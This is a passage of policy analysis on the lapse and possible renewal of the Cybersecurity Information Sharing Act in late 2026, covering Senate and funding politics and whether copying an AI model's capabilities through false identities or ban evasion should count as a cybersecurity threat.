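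Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants the law to limit censorship by CISA, which he and other Republicans accuse of suppressing conservative views, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Paul will lose the chair, which may make a long-term renewal easier.

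By early December, Congress had finished neither the defense bill nor a new funding law. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (3 December 2026) reports that the White House had sent Congress its requests for a temporary funding law lasting until 31 March. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another such law seemed inevitable, but the parties were still arguing about money for the Iran war. Congress would probably attach a short extension of the Act to the temporary funding law, as it did in September. If the funding talks failed, the Act could lapse again.

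The proposed renewal does not appear to settle whether distillation counts as a cybersecurity threat. MeriTalk's summary of Section 1706 mentions new definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, updated procedures for sharing, and provisions on using AI for cybersecurity, but not distillation or any change to the exclusion for consumer terms. The House Armed Services Committee describes the renewal only as reauthorising and modernising the Act. A new definition of AI could help if it made clear that a model's hidden reasoning counts as protected information, but it would not make copying a model a cybersecurity threat.

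Congress could settle much of the question with one sentence stating that using a false identity, or evading a ban, to copy an AI model's capabilities is a cybersecurity threat even if it also violates terms of service. Developers would still need separate rules for naming customers, because the clause on customer lists would remain.
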